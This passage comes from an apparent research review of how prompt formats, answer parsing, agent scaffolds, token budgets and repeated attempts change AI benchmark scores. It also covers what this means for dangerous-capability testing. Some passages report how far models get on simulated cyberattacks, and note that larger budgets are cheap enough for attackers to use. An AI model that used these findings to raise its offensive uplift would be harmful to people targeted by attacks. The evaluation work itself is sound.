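Two other studies suggest that the way answers are read from a model's replies matters a good deal. Sclar and colleagues scored the same small format changes in two ways. When the reply had to begin with the expected answer, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least five points, compared with 11% when the program compared the probabilities of the valid options. Su and colleagues tested 30 separators and found a spread of 45.6 points for GPT-4o on MMLU, the largest in their study on that test. However, they had to read GPT-4o's written replies with a program, and they wrote a new one because the standard program failed to parse them. Two separators, the question mark and the colon, produced most of the spread. Without them, GPT-4o scored between 61.0% and 78.6%, a range similar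 to that of the open models. If a separator led GPT-4o to phrase its replies in a way the program couldn't parse, its score would fall even if every answer was right.

The purpose of the test determines whether an answer that software can't read counts as a failure of ability. It is a real failure for a company that feeds the model's output into other software, but a measurement error for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could help someone carry out an attack, because a human would understand the reply.

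The robust accuracy of 0.04 is also low largely because it counts only questions the model answers correctly in all 26 configurations. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly in each configuration would score only about 26%. Optimistic accuracy is inflated just as much, because it counts any question answered correctly at least once. Random guessing would score more than 99.9%, so gemma4-31b's 0.98 is unimpressive. The two figures show how many answers can change between configurations, but neither is a sensible estimate of what the model knows.

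The finding that neighbouring models are tied is weaker than it looks. On average, only about 4% of the questions (154 of 3,679) were stable for both models in a pair. The other 96% accounted for 95.7% of the gap, as expected if the gap were spread evenly over all the questions. Pooling the questions instead of averaging over pairs gives 99.7%, slightly more than an even spread predicts. Requiring stability also favours questions that are very easy or very hard for all models, on which two similar models will naturally agree. The changes of winner are better evidence that rankings depend on the configuration.

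Changing the order of the answer options affects results the least. The format and the program that reads the answers stay the same, so differences in score can't come from how the answers are read. Gemma4-31b scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in all six option orders of the reference format. For some of the models, the table gives the share of questions the model got right in every version of each kind of change.

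| Model | Reference score | Lowest to highest single score | Right in all six option orders | Right with written answers and both probability versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0% | 30.6% to 88.6% | 80.3% | 21.3% |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2% | 52.0% to 83.2% | 68.9% | 51.6% |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9% | 55.9% to 80.4% | 66.2% | 47.0% |
| llama3.1-8b | 64.1% | 45.8% to 64.5% | 43.4% | 36.3% |
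| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9% | 47.6% to 66.1% | 41.1% | 37.0% |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7% | 39.5% to 60.8% | 29.4% | 26.9% |

Nearly all the movement in the grid was downward from the reference. For ten of the twelve models, the best single score was within 1.5 points of the reference score, so an evaluator who used the plain letter format would have come close to the model's best score across the 26 configurations. This fits the weaker version of the stability claim, which concerns only the best result. The strong version, that the score stays about the same in any reasonable configuration, fails badly even without the probability method.

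The conventional format doesn't always score near the top, however. In tests by Su and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B scored 59.8% on CommonsenseQA with a new line between examples and 74.9% with an exclamation mark. Parupudi's grid also leaves out solved examples and room to reason before answering, both of which might have raised the maximum score. The single-author study covers only four-option questions and open models, and Parupudi does not claim that the effect sizes carry over to the leading commercial models. The records for every question are public, though, so others can recalculate the results without running the models.

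### Does sensitivity fall as models improve?

Studies give mixed results, sometimes within a single paper, on whether larger models are less sensitive than smaller ones to wording, format and few-shot examples.

| Study | Models | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-3, 2.7 and 175 billion | Standard deviation over sets of four examples, film reviews | 10.2 | 3.3 |
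| | | The same, news topics | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3, 2.7 and 175 billion | Standard deviation over example sets and orders, film reviews | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| | | The same, subjective or objective sentences | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Spread over 30 separators, MMLU | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| | | The same, ARC-Challenge | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| | | The same, CommonsenseQA | 29.1 | 40.0 |
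| Parupudi | Llama 3.2, 3 billion, and 3.3, 70 billion | Spread over 26 configurations | 21.3 | 31.1 |
| | | Reference answers lost when option order changes | 46% | 17% |

The results of Lu and colleagues suggest a reason for these mixed results. The larger GPT-3's scores were steadier on eight of their eleven tasks. On the other three, the small version scored no better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. A model that cannot do a task at all gets a stable score because changing the prompt makes no difference. The larger model could do those three tasks to some extent, so its score could rise or fall with the prompt. Scores also vary little when a task is easy for the model, as film reviews were for the larger GPT-3, which averaged 93.9% on them.

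Option order in the grid follows the same pattern. Stronger models kept a larger share of their correct answers across all six orders, with only small exceptions among the twelve models. Parupudi links such flips to questions on which a model's two leading options are nearly tied, and stronger models should have fewer of those. However, *A, B, C, or Stable?*, a 2026 study of multiple-choice tests, reports that accuracy and sensitivity to order can diverge, so a high score does not guarantee stable answers. It also found that methods meant to remove the order bias were ineffective.

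Sclar and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-2-70B over 320 formats. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B. They scored GPT-3.5 by whether its reply began with the right answer. This method usually gives larger spreads, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller one. On a quarter of the tasks, though, GPT-3.5's spread was at least 14.8 points. Greater size did not make the Llama-2 chat models more consistent across prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion version, although average performance improved. The 70-billion version's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

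Evidence on newer commercial models comes from narrower tasks. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested three models on calculating how electricity flows through a grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most sensitive to prompt format, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least sensitive, because 90% to 96% of its answers were off by more than a fifth in every format. Adding one solved textbook example helped one of the two stronger models and hurt the other. The study concludes that format matters mainly when a model can in principle do the task but does not do it reliably.

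In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), a study of classical Arabic prose, solved examples improved GPT-4o's writing, destabilised weaker open models and made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), an automatic search for better prompts raised GPT-4.1's score by only about 1%. The model had plenty of room to improve, since its accuracy on one set of two-answer problems fell from 100% on the shallowest to 52% on the deepest, so the wording does not seem to have held it back. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested one restrictive prompt at three levels of model capability and reports that it went from helping to hurting as capability rose. It describes stronger models as generally steadier but sometimes over-sensitive to particular phrasing.

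If scores are most sensitive to prompting on tasks a model can only partly do, then sensitivity depends on both the model and the task, and it won't disappear as models improve. Better models will have steady scores on today's tests and unsteady scores on harder tests that they are just beginning to manage. Tests for dangerous capabilities often use tasks of this kind, because evaluators want to notice when a model first becomes able to do them. A steady score of 90% on school science questions is therefore little evidence that a score of 10% on an intrusion exercise is also steady.

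The changes that matter also seem to differ between older and newer models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, describes GPT-3 as sensitive to phrasing and the order of examples. Later models may no longer need carefully chosen examples, but the review reports that they can still be affected by wording, the requested output format, how a conversation is divided into turns and the tools available.

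## How much does the scaffold around a model move its score?

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the software around it only has to pass on the question and read the reply. Many current tests instead run the model as an agent that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that runs this loop, called the scaffold, determines the model's input at each step, which tools it can call and when the run ends, so it can affect a score in more ways than a prompt format can.

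Scaffolds vary enormously in size. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and divided each into seven parts: the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety checks, coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to extend the software. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, covers all seven in about 100 lines of code, while the largest run to around a million.

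### Where a run can lose a task

To fix a bug, an agent's model plans, calls a tool, reads the result, handles any errors and submits a patch (a file of code changes), which a program checks by running tests. At any of these steps, the scaffold can cause a failure on a task that the model could have solved.

Planning can go wrong because the instructions don't prompt the model to use a method it is capable of using. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCreate* that data-analysis agents often evaluated their statistical models on the same data they had fitted them to. The language model was able to hold back some data for checking, but did not do so reliably unless the scaffold stressed it. Tool calls fail when the tool is missing or awkward to use, for example when a task depends on a web page and the agent has only a command line with no internet access.

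A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once. Some scaffolds drop the oldest messages, and the model may then repeat work it has already done. Others keep all the text until the model's provider rejects the request and the run ends. Scaffolds also handle errors differently. One returns an error message to the model, which can then try something else, while another ends the run.

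Coding agents can lose a finished solution when they submit it. Hao and colleagues saw agents save their changes to the project's history before submitting, which left the submitted patch empty. Adding one check for this could raise an agent's pass rate by more than 2%.

Small losses in reliability compound over the steps of a task. If a scaffold gave a competent model a 95% chance of getting through each of five independent steps, the model would finish 77% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it would finish 95%.

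### Three scaffolds on the same questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most careful comparison of scaffolds on recent models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace publicly registered predictions before collecting data, then ran five models three times on each of the 53 questions at GAIA's easiest level and the 86 at the next.

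Each model worked in three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It was the default in the evaluation software.
- Planner-actor-rater splits the work into three roles. One writes a plan, one carries it out with tools, and one judges the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then gives the plan to the same model in a fresh prompt to carry out.

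The table shows the percentage of attempts at Level 2, the harder level, that were correct. Figures in brackets exclude runs that ended because of a software fault, while the other figures count those runs as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 (84) | 66 (82) | 14 (28) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 (74) | 60 (71) | 10 (22) |
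| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 (51) | 22 (24) | 20 (26) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 |

The fault ended 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, when a web tool returned an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise. Starace treats the figures without these runs as the corrected ones, which gives the headline gap of 28 points for Opus. That is probably too high, because the error arose when the scaffold had cleared earlier web addresses from the conversation to save space. This happens in long runs, which tend to be on hard questions, so leaving out the affected runs favours the planning scaffolds. Counting them all as failures, however, penalises those scaffolds for a fault unrelated to planning. The true gap for Opus is likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

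Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but not as predicted. Without the faulty runs, the gap at Level 1 did shrink as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

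The evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from ReAct, which had different tools from the other two scaffolds. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. This could easily account for much of the difference on tasks that depend on finding things on the web. Starace acknowledges the problem and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one.

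With the faulty runs left out, Opus's scores in the two planning scaffolds were within about one point of each other at Level 2, and Sonnet's were within about three. The difference was four points for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. At Level 1, it was 25 points for Haiku and no more than three for any other model. Haiku, the weakest model, was by far the most sensitive to how the scaffold organised the work, much as Starace had expected, but Gemini's result shows that a leading model can be sensitive too. This comparison was made after the fact on a few hundred runs per model, but it suggests that the 28 points for Opus come mainly from the change of tools, or from moving away from ReAct in general, and hardly at all from the choice between two ways of planning.

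Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although the registered plan had been to leave it on. This applied to all scaffolds, so it does not directly favour any of them. But a model that can reason at length before acting may make its own plan, so a scaffold that adds a planning step may help it less. The gaps between scaffolds might be smaller, or at least different, when people use these models normally.

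The other registered predictions had mixed results. Planner-actor-rater beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models, as predicted, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Planning ahead did not help with questions that came with documents, contrary to the prediction. When a tool returned an error partway through a Level 2 run, the agent still reached the right answer 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-executor. A step that reviews the answer might explain the difference between ReAct and planner-actor-rater, but Starace did not test this. The difference may instead arise because a fiddly browser produces errors that are harder to get past.

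*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar figures from a smaller test, which ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Scores for a single model varied by up to 26.7 points, and all three models scored lowest with ReAct. But 26.7 points is only four of the 15 tasks, and the noise from running each task only once was about half as large. No single model had a statistically significant difference between scaffolds.

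### A game that the model kept forgetting

A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules by trial and error. Human testers can solve every game, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished long commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the scaffold. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest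 messages.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning from one move to the next and replacing the dropped messages with a summary, as it does in its own products. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than a benchmark suggests, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found a larger effect with a newer model.

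ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored much higher on a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations, than on the standard harness. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 98.6% on the adapter and 62.7% on the standard harness. At high effort, the scores were 99.9% and 54.8%. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

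ARC Prize reports both scores but uses the standard harness to compare models, mainly because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, so a model that keeps good notes can make up for the missing reasoning. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should manage under these conditions. It treats the adapter score as a separate measure of how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it.

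Comparing a score from the adapter with one from the standard harness is misleading. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 points of the reported difference were not due to the change of model.

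The Astra result complicates the claim that capabilities are stable. With the same task and weights, switching between two reasonable harnesses changed the score by more than a third of the scale. An evaluator who had only the standard harness would have concluded that Astra failed to learn many of these games efficiently, even though it could learn nearly all of them with its memory intact.

### Coding agents

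Researchers have compared scaffolds most often on SWE-bench, where a model is given real bug reports from open-source projects and has to write patches that pass each project's tests. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, who reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Elicitation can include more than the scaffold, so the scaffold may account for only part of the 29-point difference. The model is also now old.

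A total score also hides differences in which tasks a model solves with each scaffold. Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source agents on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. All five used GPT-4o but had different prompts, tools and ways of working. The best agent solved 147 problems (49%), and only 52 problems were solved by all five. At least one agent solved 184 (61%), so an evaluator who used only the best scaffold would have missed 37 problems that the same model solved in another.

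Hao and colleagues treat the 37 extra problems as gains that a better scaffold could achieve, but some of them are probably luck. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts will sometimes fail with the best scaffold and succeed with a worse one. If a model using one scaffold had a 50% chance of solving each of 200 problems, it would solve about 100 in each of five runs. It would solve about 194 at least once, and only about six in every run. The comparison has no repeated runs of a single scaffold, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the scaffold from the effect of trying again.

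*LLVM-Bench* (2026) has the same problem with harder tasks, which come from the development of a widely used compiler (software that translates programs into machine code). Individual agents solved between 2.6% and 10.9% of the tasks, while 36.2% were solved by at least one agent. That total appears to pool runs with several models as well as several scaffolds, so it is weak evidence of what any one model can do. The result does show that a single low score can be a poor guide to what a determined user with several agents could achieve, at least on tasks where the user can check whether a solution works.

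### Do rankings survive a change of scaffold?

If a better scaffold raised every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same. An evaluator could then tell which of two models was more capable without knowing how capable either was.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports evidence that agents' rankings are more stable across scaffolds than their scores. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It tests whether an agent's results on a small part of a benchmark can predict its result on the whole, including for agents whose scaffold was not used to choose the tasks or fit the prediction. For those agents, predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 90% of all pairs of agents were in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were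 much worse, accounting for 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the agent's scaffold could be among those used for the prediction.

This is limited evidence that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Ndzomga ranks agents, each a model together with its scaffold, and tests whether a shorter benchmark puts them in the same order as the full one. The study did not move a set of models to a new scaffold and check whether their order held. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each. The figures are for the best method of choosing tasks on each benchmark, and the average over methods was lower, at 0.87 for rankings and 50% for scores.

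Starace's results allow the more direct check, on a small scale. With the faulty runs counted as wrong, the order of the five models at Level 2 was almost the same in all three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini took the first two places, swapping them in planner-executor, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. With the faulty runs left out, Opus was third in ReAct, first in planner-actor-rater and second in planner-executor. So the scaffold could reorder the top three models, but Sonnet and Haiku stayed fourth and fifth throughout.

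The ranking of models is much less reliable when each model has a different scaffold. GPT-5.5 beat Opus by about 21 points when both used ReAct. But with the faulty runs left out, Opus in planner-actor-rater scored seven points higher than GPT-5.5 in ReAct. Published results often mix scaffolds in this way, and the effort spent tuning them varies too. Starace notes that METR, in its study of how long a task models can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest, and that METR describes its figures as lower bounds.

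Scaffolds may also matter less than they used to for some kinds of work. Mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line program, gives the model only a command line, and SWE-bench (2025) uses it for a separate leaderboard that compares models. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although developers reported these figures themselves, for different models and at different times. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) similarly found that single agents with strong models such as Claude 4 Sonnet could compete without elaborate scaffolding. Strong models may need less help because they do more of the planning and error handling themselves.

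Still, a minimal scaffold may not get everything out of a model. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) presents a more elaborate scaffold that, with the same models, solved more problems than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and more than Anthropic's Claude Code on a harder version of the benchmark. The comparison comes from the scaffold's own developers, who had good reason to tune it well. Its advantage was often larger when a poor bug report gave few clues about where the fault was. A simple scaffold may therefore fall short mainly when the task description gives the agent little guidance.

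Results on coding also may not carry over to other work. Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, keeps its whole history, whereas the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, also minimal, discards the model's reasoning. The amount of code in a scaffold seems to matter less than whether it preserves what the model needs for the next step.

### Does the scaffold reveal ability or supply it?

Sometimes a better scaffold raises a model's score by adding an ability the model lacks, although the discussion so far has treated the higher score as evidence of what the model could already do. For example, a scaffold that contained the answers would give any model a perfect score.

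In ARC-AGI-3's own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The scaffold's builders had worked out a strategy for the first game that was of no use in the second. ARC Prize keeps such scaffolds off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'.

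Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is at the opposite end, because it helps the model use abilities it already has. The model produced all of that reasoning, and the adapter gives no hints about the games. The planning scaffolds in the GAIA comparison are similar. Their prompts tell the model to make a plan, follow it and check the format of the answer, but contain nothing about the questions.

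Many scaffolds fall somewhere between revealing an ability and supplying one. In Hao and colleagues' ReCreate system, one model studies another's failures and rewrites its scaffold, adding rules, tools and stored advice. In the main experiments, GPT-5-mini did the tasks. When a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, rewrites the scaffold, some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Hao and colleagues tested the finished scaffolds on tasks that had not been used to write them, so the improvement can't come from stored answers, but it could still come from general advice that GPT-5-mini could not have come up with. A rule to hold back some data for checking, for example, reveals an ability if the model already knows how to do that, and supplies one if the model has to learn the method from the rule.

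ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run programs. For a maze game, the model wrote its own route finder, then extended it to handle guards and moving patrols. No engineer supplied these programs, so writing them was Astra's own ability, but the computer that ran them did the search through possible routes. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

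Two checks help distinguish these cases. The first is to move the scaffold to unfamiliar tasks of the same kind, as in the ARC-AGI-3 example. The gain should carry over if it reflects the model's own ability, but it will not if it comes from a strategy stored in the scaffold. The second is to put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If it scores nearly as well, most of the score comes from the scaffold. On GAIA Level 2, Gemini scored 86% and Haiku 22% with the planner-executor scaffold, so the scaffold alone cannot account for much of Gemini's score.

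The distinction is essential for comparing models, since a difference in scores may otherwise reflect the engineers' work on the scaffolds. It matters less when assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker can use the same tools and copy a published scaffold. That assessment should include a general-purpose scaffold that doubles the model's success rate on targets the scaffold's builders had not seen, even if much of the skill is in the software, but exclude one that encodes the solution to the test's own exercises.

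## How much do token budgets and repeated attempts move a score?

A scaffold also needs a rule for when to stop, usually a token budget, a maximum number of steps or a time limit. A model that would have finished an hour later gets the same score as one that could not start the task.

Token budgets run out faster than their size suggests because an agent rereads its history before every step, and many budgets count those tokens each time. Once the history reaches 100,000 tokens, a budget of one million allows fewer than ten further steps. Many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3. The run can then continue until the budget runs out, but the summary may omit something that matters later.

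Evaluators can also let a model submit several answers within one run, where it can still see its earlier work, or attempt the problem in several separate runs, where it has no memory of the previous ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a typical setup for testing models on unsolved mathematics problems, with four runs per problem, one million output tokens per run, and compaction when necessary.

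### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The same arithmetic applies to the thirteen rounds in *PropensityBench*.

An average score does not show how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose a model scores 5% on a set of 100 problems. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem, ten attempts at each would solve about 40 of them. If it always solves the same five and never solves the others, ten attempts at each would still solve five.

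Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a result between these extremes on FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2025) reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the hardest level, one in the web app and one in Epoch's own scaffold. Each run solved six problems, four of which were the same, so together they solved eight. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the two runs would on average have had fewer than one in common and solved about eleven between them.

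Repeated attempts also stopped helping at some point. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed in every earlier run, and solved none of them. A problem that it could solve 5% of the time would have had less than a 1% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts. Both tests used models from 2025, and the problems are easier for newer models, but the results show that repeated attempts mainly help with tasks a model can already sometimes do.

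### How much larger budgets helped

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied token budgets and repeated attempts together. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and academic knowledge. They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks: a set of 71 short exercises (ten models) and a single simulated attack on a company network (five models).

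All six models used the same simple scaffold, with compaction and far more tokens than usual. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to improve its answer or try something different, up to a limit of 999 submissions. A second language model stopped the run if it judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Each model had ten runs on every task. In five, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

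The table shows how many percentage points the models gained, on average, between the budget evaluators usually allow and the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain, model not told if right | Gain, model told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
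| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are misleading, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range. For TerminalBench, that corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes, so many published tests stop much earlier. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a summary of the same research, instead compares budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, and finds that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%, roughly as much as on mathematics and academic questions.

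The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The study used only the twelve public problems, so a gain of nearly 12 points is less than one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied between models, by about ten points either side of the average.

### Where the curves flattened

If a model's score stops rising well before the largest budget, the evaluator has some reason to think more tokens would not help, at least in that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the end of the range, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

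All six models' scores on HealthBench leveled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model kept improving beyond the usual budget, but when the models were not told which answers were right, five of the six leveled off before 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the cybersecurity exercises were still improving at 50 million.

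A curve that was "still improving" may have been improving only slightly. Each model made 430 runs on TerminalBench in each condition, so two late successes were enough to put its curve above the threshold. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one was enough. The curves also can't go down, because a run kept its credit once the model had submitted a correct answer, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. They can therefore hide any harm from working too long.

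McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the curves on HealthBench may be flat because the models lack the medical knowledge, the automatic grader cannot recognise better answers, or the scaffold is poorly suited to the task. In the last two cases, the flat curves would not show the limit of the models' ability.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Newer models unsurprisingly scored higher at the largest budgets on most of the benchmarks. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens is a better test of whether they benefit more from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured how closely this gain followed release date, on a scale where 1 means that a newer model always gained more and 0 means no relationship. The value was 0.94 for the cybersecurity exercises and 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. With six models,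 a value of 0.60 could easily be chance. The cybersecurity result, with ten models, is much stronger evidence.

The newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more often. In four of the six benchmarks that allowed the comparison, they also used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve, though the savings were uneven. AISI notes that, despite improving on average, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

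An earlier cybersecurity study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), had similar results. AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested models from before November 2025 and models from that month on their private exercises. Larger budgets helped both groups, but helped the newer models more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the last. A run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so even many poorly funded attackers could afford it.

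The effect was also large on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one belonging to a company and one controlling industrial equipment. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. At a fixed 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Most of the progress between generations was therefore visible at a fixed budget. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps.

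According to AISI, fixed budgets understate newer models because long tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needed millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly affects the score of a weak model, which would have failed those tasks anyway, but it lowers the score of a strong model that could have solved them with more tokens.

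AISI estimated this effect using time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cybersecurity exercises, the best recent models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, which is roughly the difference between doubling every eight months and doubling every five.

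The 14-hour figure is probably unreliable. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the longest exercise in the set was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than anything the models had attempted. AISI also reports that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate time horizons. The later estimate uses a different statistical method, but no method can do much to make up for a lack of harder tasks. Individual results still show a gap between budgets. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

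AISI keeps the cap for its long-term trend because the cap makes models from different years comparable and leaves room to measure improvement. That is reasonable for tracking progress but a poor way to find out what a new model can do. Readers often can't tell which kind of test a published score came from. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, and 69% did not state a token budget.

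### Does repeated submission measure skill or search?

If a scaffold tells a model whenever an answer is wrong and lets it try up to 999 times, the model might find the right answer by elimination. Its score would then measure search as much as skill. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent the simplest version of this, trying every option.

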